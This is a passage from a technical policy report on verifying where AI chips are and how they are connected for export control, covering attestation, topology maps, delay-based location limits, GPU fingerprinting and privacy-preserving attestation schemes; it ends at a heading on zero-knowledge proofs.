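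A snapshot can also make an honest cluster look suspicious. Nvidia publishes one set of reference values for both switches in a tray because they should run the same firmware, but its *SPDM Reference Measurements* notes that the switches may differ briefly during an update. A regulator that finds such a mismatch should repeat the check before accusing anybody.

Broken hardware causes a similar problem. If 0.1 per cent of GPUs are offline at any time, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one GPU in a rack fails to reply is

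1 − 0.999⁷² ≈ 7%

In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, about ten would fail to reply on average, and all 10,000 would reply only about once in 22,000 attempts. A rule that the whole cluster must pass would therefore fail honest owners almost every time. The regulator needs to know which GPUs are missing, so it can check whether the same ones are absent every week. Totals like those in *SEDA* would not identify them.

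A broken part need not stop the rest of the rack. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin racks can keep running with some switch trays missing, and can reroute traffic when a switch goes offline. Even if an owner is telling the truth that half a rack is out of service for repairs, the other half can still be training a model.

In practice, the owner's equipment will also collect the reports. In a switch tray, for example, an outside verifier communicates with the management controller rather than with the security chips themselves. Because each chip signs its own report, a compromised controller could drop reports but not forge them. If the regulator knows which reports to expect, it can treat a missing report like a missing GPU.

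### Mapping the connections

The regulator needs evidence of topology, meaning which parts are connected to which, to tell whether GPUs form one large cluster or a hundred small ones. A list of healthy GPUs does not show this.

One way to get it would be to have the parts at both ends of a link sign a statement about it. Suppose a GPU reports that its port 3 leads to switch 4, and switch 4 reports that its port 17 leads to that GPU. If both statements are signed and agree, the verifier can add the connection to a map. In a Blackwell NVL72 rack, each GPU has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, so a complete map has

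72 × 18 = 1,296 links

and needs 2,592 signed entries. The pattern is the same in every rack, so a missing or unexpected link would be obvious.

The parts must identify each other over the link itself. If a GPU got its neighbours' identities from the driver on the owner's server, the owner could falsify the record of which parts are connected. The two ends could exchange nonces over the link when it starts and check each other's signatures. They would have to repeat the exchange after every interruption to the link, because somebody might have moved the cable.

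Nvidia already has a small version of this. Its *Attestation* directs users of the eight-GPU Hopper server to a verifier program for the switches, which also compares the identifiers that the GPUs and switches report for one another. The program covers a single server, where the wiring is fixed at the factory.

NVLink is a fairly easy case because Nvidia makes both the GPUs and the switches, and because an NVL72 rack connects only 72 GPUs. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs fills about 139 of these racks, so a perfect NVLink map would show 139 separate groups of GPUs. Ethernet or InfiniBand, the two main types of network between racks, connects these groups into one training cluster. A Blackwell GPU can exchange 1,800 gigabytes a second over NVLink, counting both directions, but only about 200 through its network card, which is still enough to train a model across many racks.

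Signed link partners would reveal less on these networks. A network card is usually connected to a switch, which may pass its data to any of thousands of machines. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so a full map needs evidence from every switch. Data centres buy those switches from several suppliers and arrange them differently. The manual for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches has a section on attestation with a TPM, but a TPM is meant to record what software a switch starts, not where its cables go.

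A complete map of the cables could also mislead. In many data centres the network connects every machine to every other, including storage and the servers of unrelated customers. The map might show 100,000 GPUs in one network when 50 customers were each using 2,000 of them separately. To know which GPUs were training a model together, the regulator would need evidence of which ones had exchanged data.

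Operators already have management software that displays the layout of a whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues consider this software the easiest solution when the owner is cooperative, but doubt that a government could rely on it if the owner had a reason to tamper with it.

### Checks at the network interface

O'Gara and colleagues discuss two ways to limit a cluster as well as observe it. Under the fixed-set approach, which RAND researchers proposed in 2024, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod in which they can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Under the adjustable-cap approach, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and refuses connections to new chips once it reaches its limit. Only an authorised body such as a regulator could raise the limit.

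Either approach could use encryption to enforce membership. If every chip encrypts the data it sends to other chips, a chip without the right key cannot take part even if it is plugged in. Whoever issues the keys would then have a list of the cluster's members that did not depend on the cabling. This suits Ethernet and InfiniBand particularly well, because it works through any number of switches.

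Some of the hardware for this has arrived since O'Gara and colleagues held their workshop in August 2024. They noted that the H100 could encrypt its link to the processor but would probably need more circuitry to encrypt NVLink. Blackwell now has that circuitry, and Nvidia's ConnectX-9 cards can encrypt traffic between GPUs in different racks. But these features are meant to keep customers' data secret, and the customers or their cloud company control the keys. For a regulator to count the chips in a cluster, each chip would have to accept only keys from an issuer the regulator trusted, or sign a list of the other chips it shared keys with.

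A pod with a fixed set of chips would also shrink with every failure, while one that accepts replacements would need a secure way to authorise them. O'Gara and colleagues leave this as an open question. They also warn that tampering with a few devices might be enough to connect clusters that appear separate, which would be much cheaper than tampering with every chip. Researchers are also developing ways to train models over slower connections, and if these work well enough, limiting fast connections will no longer limit the size of a training run.

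Petrie and Aarne propose building the check into the network card. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, use a guarantee processor like the one in Ansari's comparison of meters, but here it tests compliance with agreed rules. For stronger guarantees, they recommend a version called the interlock, in which this processor sits directly in the path of the accelerator's data and can check the data without relying on what happens inside the accelerator.

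A modified network card is a natural place for the interlock because data for other machines already has to pass through it. A third party might be able to build one without the chipmaker's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a system built into the accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Replacing network cards in existing machines could be much faster. The cards would communicate over encrypted and authenticated connections, so they could jointly check whether a whole training run follows a rule, such as a limit on its total computation.

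The added part would be easier to separate from the GPU than one built into the chip, so Petrie and Aarne combine it with a secure enclosure around the hardware. They argue that for verification alone, the enclosure only has to make tampering evident, because an owner could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. A system that also has to prevent future misuse would need to disable the accelerator if someone tampered with it.

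The growth of NVLink weakens the design because data between the 72 GPUs in a rack travels over NVLink and never reaches the network card. The card could check only what one rack sends to another, treating each rack as a single unit. That may be acceptable for a rule about clusters of thousands of GPUs, but for a rule about smaller clusters, the guarantee processor would need another way to observe the GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a separate device in one of an NVL72 tray's drive slots might read the GPUs' memory directly. Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks such access, though they think Nvidia may have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several machines.

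### Chips that never report

All the methods so far rely on chips that take part in attestation. If 10,000 GPUs attest perfectly and sign a complete map of their connections, the regulator knows that those 10,000 exist, but not whether the owner has another 2,000 in a separate building. No signature can rule out these extra chips, because a chip can attest only to itself and, at most, its neighbours.

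The regulator can compare the number of chips that attest with sales records. If the export register lists 10,000 GPUs for a customer and 9,900 attest, 100 are unaccounted for, and the register shows which ones. Remote attestation is so cheap that the regulator might as well request it from all 10,000. But chips like those in the Malaysian smuggling case could keep attesting after they had been moved.

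A challenge in person, in which a registered GPU signs a nonce in front of an inspector, is stronger evidence. It takes time and may interrupt a customer's work, so the inspector can check only a sample. If *m* of 10,000 registered GPUs are missing and the inspector chooses *n* at random, the chance of overlooking all the missing ones is roughly

P(overlook all) ≈ (1 − *m*/10,000)ⁿ

With 100 missing and 300 challenges, this is about 5 per cent, as in the earlier example of tampered servers, but it depends heavily on how many are missing.

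| Missing GPUs out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 challenges overlook all of them | Challenges needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 74% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 5% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | About 30 |

Random challenges are therefore good at finding the large diversions that matter most for training big models, but poor at finding a handful of stolen chips. In the Malaysian case, one visit after the shipment would have been enough to detect the diversion, because all the chips were gone.

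The inspector has to choose the GPUs, and the owner should have little time to fetch them. With a week's notice, an owner could move one set of GPUs between sites to pass each inspection. Challenging several sites at once would prevent this, because each GPU has its own key and can't be in two places. The inspector would also have to allow for broken GPUs, which cannot sign anything. Owners could keep these for inspection, with their serial numbers intact. The export rules would have to cover cases where an owner can produce neither a signature nor a broken GPU.

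Challenges cannot find a GPU that was never registered, because the inspector selects GPUs only from the register. Such a GPU might predate the register, come from another customer's diverted order, or be made by another manufacturer. Even if the inspector challenged all 10,000 registered GPUs and every one replied, an unregistered cluster next door would remain undetected.

The regulator can reduce this gap by making the register more complete. Nvidia gives every GPU its own identity certificate, so the number of certificates should equal the number of chips sold, in stock or scrapped. Auditors could compare that total with the factory's production records. This would cover Nvidia's recent chips well, but not chips from a Chinese maker that did not share its records.

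Topology evidence can help detect an unregistered GPU that is connected to registered equipment. If an attested switch had to report what was connected to every port, the GPU would show up as an unknown device. An owner could avoid this by keeping unregistered GPUs on a separate network with switches that never report.

To find a cluster like that, investigators need evidence from outside the chips, such as electricity use, purchases of cooling equipment, satellite images or a tip from an employee. For example, if a site has 50 registered racks that each use 120 kilowatts, the racks should use about 6 megawatts in total. If the site draws 12 megawatts and its owner cannot explain the difference, an inspector has a good reason to search the rest of the site.

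## Third-party demonstrations on existing GPUs

Electricity records and inspections can reveal hidden GPUs, but somebody has to investigate each site. Researchers outside the chipmakers have looked for evidence they can collect remotely from GPUs already in data centres. Some measure how long a GPU takes to reply to work out how far away it could be. Others measure tiny physical differences between chips, so that a regulator could recognise a GPU without trusting the keys its manufacturer installed.

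### Turning a delay into a distance

Much of the public discussion of location checks draws on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Their design uses the timed, signed challenge described in the first section. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

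maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The earlier limit of 1,500 kilometres for the same delay used the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about one and a half times the speed used here.

IAPS illustrates the method with a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip. The nearest server is in Osaka. The company either installs the chip in Tokyo, as it should, or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai.

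| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 milliseconds | 24.24 milliseconds |
| Maximum distance from Osaka | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Actual distance from Osaka | About 400 km | About 1,400 km |
| What the regulator can conclude | The chip is not in China | The chip may be in China |

The times are averages for ordinary traffic between data centres, so no GPU was involved. IAPS treats the second result only as a reason to investigate, because a slow connection from Tokyo could also explain it.

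The actual distances are much shorter than the limits because internet traffic rarely takes a direct route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of about 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. A delay of 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 kilometres, which cannot rule out any location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

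A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, since some radio and laser links are faster than fibre. But the limit for the chip in Tokyo would then grow to about 1,400 kilometres, far enough to reach part of north-eastern China, and an honest owner would fail the check. Based on experiments with ping times, IAPS thinks this stricter rule might wrongly fail more than half of chips.

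#### The time it takes to sign

The time the server measures includes the time the GPU takes to sign its answer. Every millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the limit on the GPU's distance, unless the server subtracts it. The server can safely subtract only time that the owner cannot shorten.

A complete Nvidia attestation is much too slow to use as the timed reply. The *Confidential compute attestation guide* from the GPU rental company io.net tells customers to expect 45 to 60 seconds for the first check and at least 30 for later ones. A 30-second reply could come from 3 million kilometres away, so its timing would not show where on Earth the GPU is. The verifier should therefore finish the full attestation beforehand and time only a short exchange in which the GPU signs a nonce.

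The GPU itself has to sign the reply, because a reply from the server's software would be only host telemetry. A follow-up to the IAPS report with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that most AI accelerators cannot run the network protocol. The server's processor therefore has to run it and should only pass on messages the GPU has signed.

Congestion adds a delay that changes from minute to minute. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an essay on LessWrong, attributes false alarms to fixed allowances for this delay, and proposes combining the cryptographic exchange with an ordinary ping to measure congestion at that moment. But any machine can answer an unsigned ping, so the regulator shouldn't use one to tighten the limit for an owner it suspects. Repeating the signed exchange is safer. The follow-up design suggests taking about 20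 measurements in a row and keeping the shortest, because congestion can only lengthen a round trip.

#### Why several servers help

One server can place the GPU within a circle on the map, and a second server can rule out much of that circle. Suppose two servers are 1,500 kilometres apart and each places the GPU within 1,000 kilometres of itself. The GPU must be where the circles overlap, a lens-shaped area 500 kilometres wide and about 1,300 long. Extra servers also make it more likely that at least one has a direct route to the data centre.

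Carleton University researchers designed a related test for internet users, in which three servers measure delays to a device and to one another to check whether the device is inside the triangle they form. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) addresses the problem of servers that give false readings. It has participants sign their measurements and combines them in a way that tolerates a large share of false ones. That protection could matter for a network spread over many countries. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the servers was enough to move the estimated location by about 700 kilometres.

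Some methods estimate the most likely location from typical delays between known places. The follow-up design draws a curve that about 95 per cent of past measurements satisfy, which gives a smaller area than the speed-of-light limit does. The document cites earlier research with errors of about 100 kilometres in Europe, using 80 servers. However, the curve is not a physical limit. About one honest measurement in 20 would fall outside it, and an owner with an unusually fast private connection could appear closer than they were. IAPS also cites a study in which added delays moved such an estimate by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. A regulator could use the estimate to choose sites for inspection, but should rely on the physical limit to certify that a chip is outside a restricted country.

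### What the IAPS design requires

The chip needs its own secret key in secure storage, a way to answer challenges, and software to communicate with the servers. IAPS thinks existing security modules in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably do this after a firmware update. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the server can do the timing.

The servers can be ordinary machines with fast connections, but they need protection against hacking and physical interference. IAPS very tentatively estimates that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Thirty-six servers would then cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, consistent with the report's overall estimate of less than $1 million.

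Later estimates, such as the one from CSIS, are higher partly because they assume servers near every major group of data centres. The 2024 design only has to show that a chip is outside a restricted country, so a few servers would be enough for all of South America, but cities in East Asia might each need their own. Chips near borders are the hardest to verify. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need a round trip of under one millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

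IAPS expects location checks to deter companies that fear exposure, but does not claim they would stop every smuggler. A government that didn't mind being caught could probably get around them at some expense. The report also leaves open who should run the servers and how to protect the keys.

### The H100 demonstration

Supporters of location checks say the checks already work on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s using timing servers on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. If the report is right, a regulator could rent servers instead of building them, though it would have to trust Google about where they were.

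Transformer does not name the team behind the demonstration or give the number of GPUs, the distances, the accuracy or the time the GPUs took to sign. It also does not mention any attempt to deceive the system.

Other accounts don't fill these gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the bill, states that working prototypes exist on H100s, again without naming who built them. It puts the accuracy of the method at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres, but cites no test. To establish an 80-kilometre limit, a server would need a round trip of

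2 × 80 ÷ 200 = 0.8 milliseconds

including any signing time that it couldn't safely subtract. That would require a server close to almost every data centre.

A research funder was more cautious. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions an initial prototype but lists several open research questions. The funder asks applicants for accuracy of about 100 to 500 kilometres, robust protection against sophisticated deception, and evidence that the system could work across many data centres, so the prototype had probably not achieved these yet.

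The published evidence makes it reasonable to believe that an H100 has answered a timed challenge, but it doesn't show how well the method works, or whether it works at all when the GPU's owner is dishonest.

### Lucid Computing's planned tests

Lucid Computing is developing location checks and other ways to verify AI hardware. It has published a plan for testing them against attackers, but no results yet. According to *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version of the testbed will use two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on them. The company wants to verify where the GPUs are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded.

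Lucid plans to add hardware to the servers. A separate board will start before the rest of the server, check the firmware of the server's components and sign readings of the server's power use. This could address a weakness of Fleet Intelligence, whose power readings pass through software that the owner controls. A programmable network card will observe and limit traffic, and another machine in the cluster will compare this evidence with a signed list of the jobs that the institute declared.

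The institute will control the attacks. Its testers will write their own plan, which Lucid will not see in advance. Before testing starts, both sides will agree on how to publish the results, including failures. This is much better than a company testing its own product. Lucid's targets include detecting an unauthorised move of the GPUs and estimating computation from power use to within 10 per cent. It has set no target for location accuracy or the number of false alarms.

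Lucid sets an 18-month timeline. It describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators as an unsolved problem and says the system cannot verify undeclared GPUs. It also says the result will probably not be good enough for a treaty.

Lucid Computing's existing product depends on the chipmakers' keys. The company's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how customers can download the evidence behind an attestation result, including the certificates that lead to the hardware maker's root certificate, and check it themselves.

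### Recognising a GPU by its physical differences

If an owner extracted a GPU's key, another machine could use it to answer a location challenge, and the regulator would time the wrong machine's response. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by its behaviour instead. Manufacturing makes every GPU slightly different, even within the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used small differences in the speed of a GPU's processing units to distinguish otherwise identical devices through a web browser.

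An Nvidia GPU groups its processing cores into blocks called streaming multiprocessors, and an H200 has 132 of them. Tee and Happel's program makes these blocks race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach the counter depends partly on tiny differences in the chip, and the program records that order over many rounds as a fingerprint.

To prevent replays, the program starts from a number called a seed, which determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. The procedure is as follows:

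1. Before a GPU is sold, the regulator or manufacturer runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results.
2. Later, a server sends the GPU one seed that it has never used before.
3. The GPU runs the program and returns the fingerprint.
4. The server compares it with the stored results and checks how long the reply took.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program 20 times on each, ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and 100 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100) when they took the better match from two. The fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues proposed could identify a GPU's model but not the individual GPU.

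These are good results for a first test, but an export register would cover many more GPUs. At 98.8 per cent accuracy, a single round of checks on 10,000 GPUs would misidentify about 120 of them. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more runs per GPU. They have not established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart, a change of temperature or years of use.

Registration would take time too. A daily check for five years needs 1,826 unused seeds. With eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording them would take

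1,826 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 11.8 hours

for each GPU. Monthly checks would need only 60 seeds and about 23 minutes. For GPUs already abroad, an inspector would have to do this on site, after confirming which chip was which.

#### Why the fingerprint is hard to time

Tee and Happel did not test location, and the length of each run would make that difficult. The server has to subtract the 2.9 seconds of computing from the total delay. If the owner could make the program just 1 per cent faster, they would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide

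29 × 100 = 2,900 kilometres

The distance from Kuala Lumpur to southern China is less than that. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the program or simulate the chip, and call for repeated testing by people who try to do so. They also suggest developing many fingerprint programs, so that an owner who defeated one could not be sure which would come next.

### Topology certificates

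*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines a physical fingerprint with a location measurement. It addresses the case of a customer who rents a GPU and suspects the cloud company of supplying a different one or running it in another country. The customer needs no special access and no key from Nvidia.

The program measures how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. It times one multiprocessor at a time so that the others don't affect the measurements. This produces a table of delays that reflects the chip's internal layout. The program reduces the table to a short summary and combines hashes of the summary, the program and the settings in a certificate, along with the network evidence. A verifier can check the certificate without a GPU.

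Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs, a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. To check stability, they ran the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took a snapshot about once a minute. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average delay. This is very stable, but a six-hour test of one chip is little evidence of how the pattern might change over several years.

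The test of identity is less convincing. Alpay and Alpay took 358 sets of delays, one for each multiprocessor in one RTX 5090 and one RTX PRO 6000, and their method assigned every set to the correct GPU. But the two chips are different models, with different numbers of multiprocessors and amounts of cache memory. The result doesn't show that the method could distinguish two B200s, and Alpay and Alpay leave that question to earlier research.

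The method is more useful for checking which model a customer has received. The H200's multiprocessors fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side of the memory took 31 cycles longer. The B200, which is made of two joined pieces of silicon, had two groups of 74 and an extra delay of 30 cycles. The older V100 showed no such division, so a cloud company that substituted one for a B200 would have trouble hiding it from a customer who could run the test.

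#### The location measurements

For the location check, Alpay and Alpay used the same signal speed in fibre as IAPS. They began with a GPU in Sofia and got replies from 30 of 48 measuring points. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 kilometres, which ruled out cities such as Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik.

They got much better results from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices.

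| GPU | Devices that replied | Nearest device's limit | Distance between estimated and claimed location | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | Up to 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Up to 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The difference comes mainly from how close the nearest device was. For the B200, one device reported a delay that was impossibly short for its distant registered location, which was probably wrong. The other 168 agreed with one another, so Alpay and Alpay could discard that reading. With only one or two servers, they might not have noticed the error.

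These figures describe the location of the server's network connection, not the GPU's. The RIPE Atlas devices timed replies from an open port on the server, and nothing in those replies came from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay because another GPU could not reproduce it. But a full snapshot takes about 2.5 seconds, and the nearest device received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the fingerprint cannot have been part of the timed exchange. The certificate records both the fingerprint and the timing evidence and would reveal a later change to either, but it does not prove that they came from the same building.

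Alpay and Alpay say that the certificate is not tamper-proof, does not verify firmware and is weaker than the manufacturer's attestation where that is available. They present it as a check for cooperative hosts. An export regulator would be in a worse position than the rental customer they describe, because the GPU's owner would run the measuring program and could report false numbers.

### How the demonstrations compare

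| Project | What it has shown | Whose keys it relies on | Did it treat the owner as hostile? | GPUs | Public code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 demonstration reported by Transformer | An H100 can answer a location challenge; accuracy unpublished | The manufacturer's | No information | No information | No information |
| Lucid Computing | No test results yet | Hardware makers', with extra hardware | Yes, in the planned attacks | 16 H100s planned | Promised |
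| Tee and Happel | GPUs of the same model can be told apart | Nobody's, but the stored fingerprints must be reliable | In the design, but nobody attacked it | 24 H200s | Yes |
| Alpay and Alpay | A GPU's model and its server's approximate location | Nobody's | They distrust the cloud company, but tested no dishonest one | Five, all different models | Yes |

The most useful next step might be to combine parts of these projects. A regulator could run a timed challenge every day, which the GPU's key can probably sign quickly enough, and occasionally check the GPU's fingerprint, which takes seconds but does not depend on the key. An owner who had stolen the key could still pass the daily test, but would need access to the original GPU, or a very good simulation of it, to pass the fingerprint check. This would make copied keys less useful, but it would not prove where the GPU was, because a GPU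 running in another country could supply the fingerprint from there.

None of the four projects has published a test in which someone moved a registered GPU across a border and tried to make it appear still in its old location. None has measured how often a signed location check raises a false alarm or misses a move, tried one on thousands of GPUs, or followed the same chips for years.

A convincing trial would use many GPUs of the same model, and the people running the timing servers would not know which ones had moved. It would also need many honest checks. If 100 independent checks produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would mean about 300 false alarms in a fleet of 10,000. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 checks with no false alarms. Lucid's plan comes closest to such a trial because its testers may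 move the GPUs. But even if Lucid detected 16 independent moves out of 16, the true detection rate could be as low as 83 per cent.

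## Proving compliance without revealing the workload

A regulator that could track every GPU would also have a detailed record of its owner's business, which honest owners have good reasons to keep private. Cryptographers have spent more than twenty years developing ways to prove that a machine follows a rule without revealing much else about it.

### What ordinary attestation discloses

An Nvidia attestation report contains the GPU's permanent identity and the exact versions of its driver and VBIOS. One report reveals little, but a regulator that checks every day builds up a history of that GPU.

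| What the reports contain | What a reader could infer after several months |
|---|---|
| Permanent identities | The size of the fleet, when the firm bought more GPUs, and which ones it sold or lost |
| Firmware versions | How quickly the firm installs fixes, and which machines still have a known flaw |
| Times of replies and resets | Outages and maintenance schedules |
| Location limits or network addresses | Movement of GPUs between sites |
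| Signed link partners, if chips reported them | How the firm divides its GPUs among jobs or customers |

Customers who see the identities can learn some of this too. Suppose a customer rents 100 GPUs one week and 100 the next, the cloud company assigns them at random, and five identities appear in both weeks. The customer can then estimate the size of the whole fleet:

100 × 100 ÷ 5 = 2,000 GPUs

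A competitor could rent GPUs just to find this out.

Sadeghi and Stüble (2004) point out in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that exact versions also help attackers, who no longer have to analyse the machine first. They also worried about discrimination, for example by a film distributor that refused to serve computers running Linux. A foreign government could similarly worry that a US regulator would hold a list of vulnerable machines in the country's data centres, or reject firmware for political reasons. Petrie and Aarne add that under an international agreement, there may be no organisation that every country would trust with such a close view of its AI programme.

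Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 registered GPUs and a licence with two rules. Every GPU must run one of six approved firmware releases, and no more than 2,000 GPUs may train together. The company is willing to prove it follows both rules, but not to disclose which releases it uses or how it divides its GPUs. With ordinary attestation, it would have to hand over 10,000 reports and a map of its cluster.

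### Direct anonymous attestation

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which they designed for the TPM. An earlier TPM specification had relied on a trusted authority to give each chip a pseudonym, and critics objected to that authority's power over users' privacy. Chen's *Direct Anonymous Attestation* explains that a DAA signature convinces the verifier that a qualified signer produced it, without revealing which one.

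The verifier and the chip need a third party, the issuer, which admits chips to the group of qualified signers. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, a draft that has since expired, add this role to those in *RFC 9334*. Nvidia would be the obvious issuer for its own GPUs. The messages go in this order:

1. The chip proves its permanent identity to the issuer once. It also chooses a secret number *f* and sends the issuer a disguised version of it.
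2. The issuer signs the disguised number, which gives the chip a membership credential.
3. Later, the verifier sends a nonce.
4. The chip and its host computer sign the report and attach a proof that the signer holds a credential for its secret.
5. The verifier checks the proof with the issuer's public key, which is the same for every chip in the group.

In the example, the regulator would receive 10,000 DAA signatures on its nonce, each with a firmware hash. It would know that a genuine chip had made each signature and which firmware release that chip ran, but not which chip it was. DAA would not address the size of the groups.

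The regulator still has to trust the issuer to admit only real chips, and the owner has to trust the protocol to protect privacy. Smyth, Ryan and Chen showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that corrupt administrators could exploit a weakness in the scheme to violate users' privacy.

Anonymity also makes a stolen key more dangerous. An owner who extracts the key from an ordinary GPU can impersonate only that GPU, but a fully anonymous signature could have come from any chip in the group. If someone publishes the stolen key, verifiers can recognise and reject signatures made with it. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) describes a scheme that can also exclude a chip based on a suspicious signature, even if nobody has found the chip's key.

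GPUs would mainly need new keys and firmware, since Nvidia's chips currently sign with individually certified keys. Signing would take more computation than an ordinary signature does, but a GPU that attests once an hour could easily handle it.

#### Pseudonyms for one regulator

Full anonymity would make direct anonymous attestation (DAA) almost useless for export control. An owner who had moved 9,999 of 10,000 GPUs elsewhere could have the remaining one sign 10,000 times, and the regulator could not distinguish this from all 10,000 signing once each.

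DAA has an option that solves this problem. According to Chen, users can choose whether a particular verifier may link different signatures from the same signer. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008), in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*, call this user-controlled traceability. To make its signatures linkable, the chip adds a pseudonym that depends on its secret and on the verifier's name:

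pseudonym = Hash(verifier's name)^*f*

The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to recover *f* from the result. A chip always has the same pseudonym for BIS but a different one for a Malaysian regulator, so the two agencies cannot match their records. An export regulator would have to make this option compulsory.

BIS could now count the chips. If it received 9,900 different pseudonyms, it would know that 100 GPUs were missing and could check whether the same 100 were absent every week.

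BIS would still not know the serial numbers of the missing chips. The exporter could have each GPU produce its BIS pseudonym before shipment, and give an independent body a sealed list matching pseudonyms to serial numbers. That body would open an entry only after its pseudonym had been absent for, say, 30 days. BIS could then look for the 100 missing chips without learning anything about the daily behaviour of the other 9,900. Both sides would have to trust the independent body. If they could not agree on one, they could encrypt the list so that opening an entry required keys from both BIS and the buyer's government, but either government could then block an investigation.

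The parties could also add a date to the verifier's name. With "BIS, March 2027", every pseudonym would change at the end of the month, and BIS could no longer follow a chip from month to month. This would protect the owner better but make it harder for BIS to notice that the same chips were always absent. Since BIS already knows from the export register what each company bought, a pseudonym that lasts a year seems a reasonable compromise. It would hide which chip had which firmware or moved between sites, but last long enough for BIS to detect a diversion.

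### Property-based attestation

DAA does not conceal the firmware version. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a machine should attest to a property, such as "runs approved firmware", instead of its exact configuration. Their design needs a third party that both sides trust to decide which configurations have the property. In the example this could be a testing laboratory:

1. The laboratory examines a firmware release and signs a property certificate, which states that firmware with hash *h* is approved.
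2. The regulator sends the GPU a nonce *n*, the property it wants and the laboratory's public key.
3. The owner's software gives the GPU the matching certificate.
4. The GPU checks the laboratory's signature and compares the hash in the certificate with its own measurement.
5. If they match, the GPU signs the property and the nonce.

The signature in an ordinary report covers *n* ‖ *h*. Here it is

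signature = Sign(private key, *n* ‖ "approved")

and the hash never leaves the owner's site. The regulator would receive 10,000 approvals without learning which of the six releases each GPU ran. If the GPUs signed with DAA, it would not learn their permanent identities either.

Sadeghi and Stüble also describe a variant with group signatures, which let any member of a group sign on its behalf. The members here are configurations, so each approved release gets its own private key, and a single public key verifies signatures from all of them. The laboratory can add new releases and exclude any that turn out to be flawed.

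Both versions depend heavily on the laboratory. Sadeghi and Stüble consider it difficult, if not impossible, for a machine to work out its own properties from its configuration, so someone has to examine each release. If the laboratory certified a release by mistake, every GPU running it would pass. When researchers found a flaw, the regulator would have no list of versions to recheck, so it would have to withdraw the certificate and wait for new reports. Short-lived certificates would help, though Sadeghi and Stüble call that solution simple but unsatisfying.

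The privacy also has limits. If the laboratory had approved only one release, a result of "approved" would reveal the version. Changes to the list can also disclose information. Suppose the laboratory withdraws the fourth release on Monday, and 300 GPUs that passed that morning fail on Tuesday. The regulator can infer that those 300 were probably running the fourth release. A grace period for updates would hide most of this, unless the laboratory had an urgent reason to withdraw the release.

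The calculation adds little more computation than one signature check. But GPUs already in use do not perform this check, and only the manufacturer can change their firmware. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore looked for a method that could start from the reports these chips already produce.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

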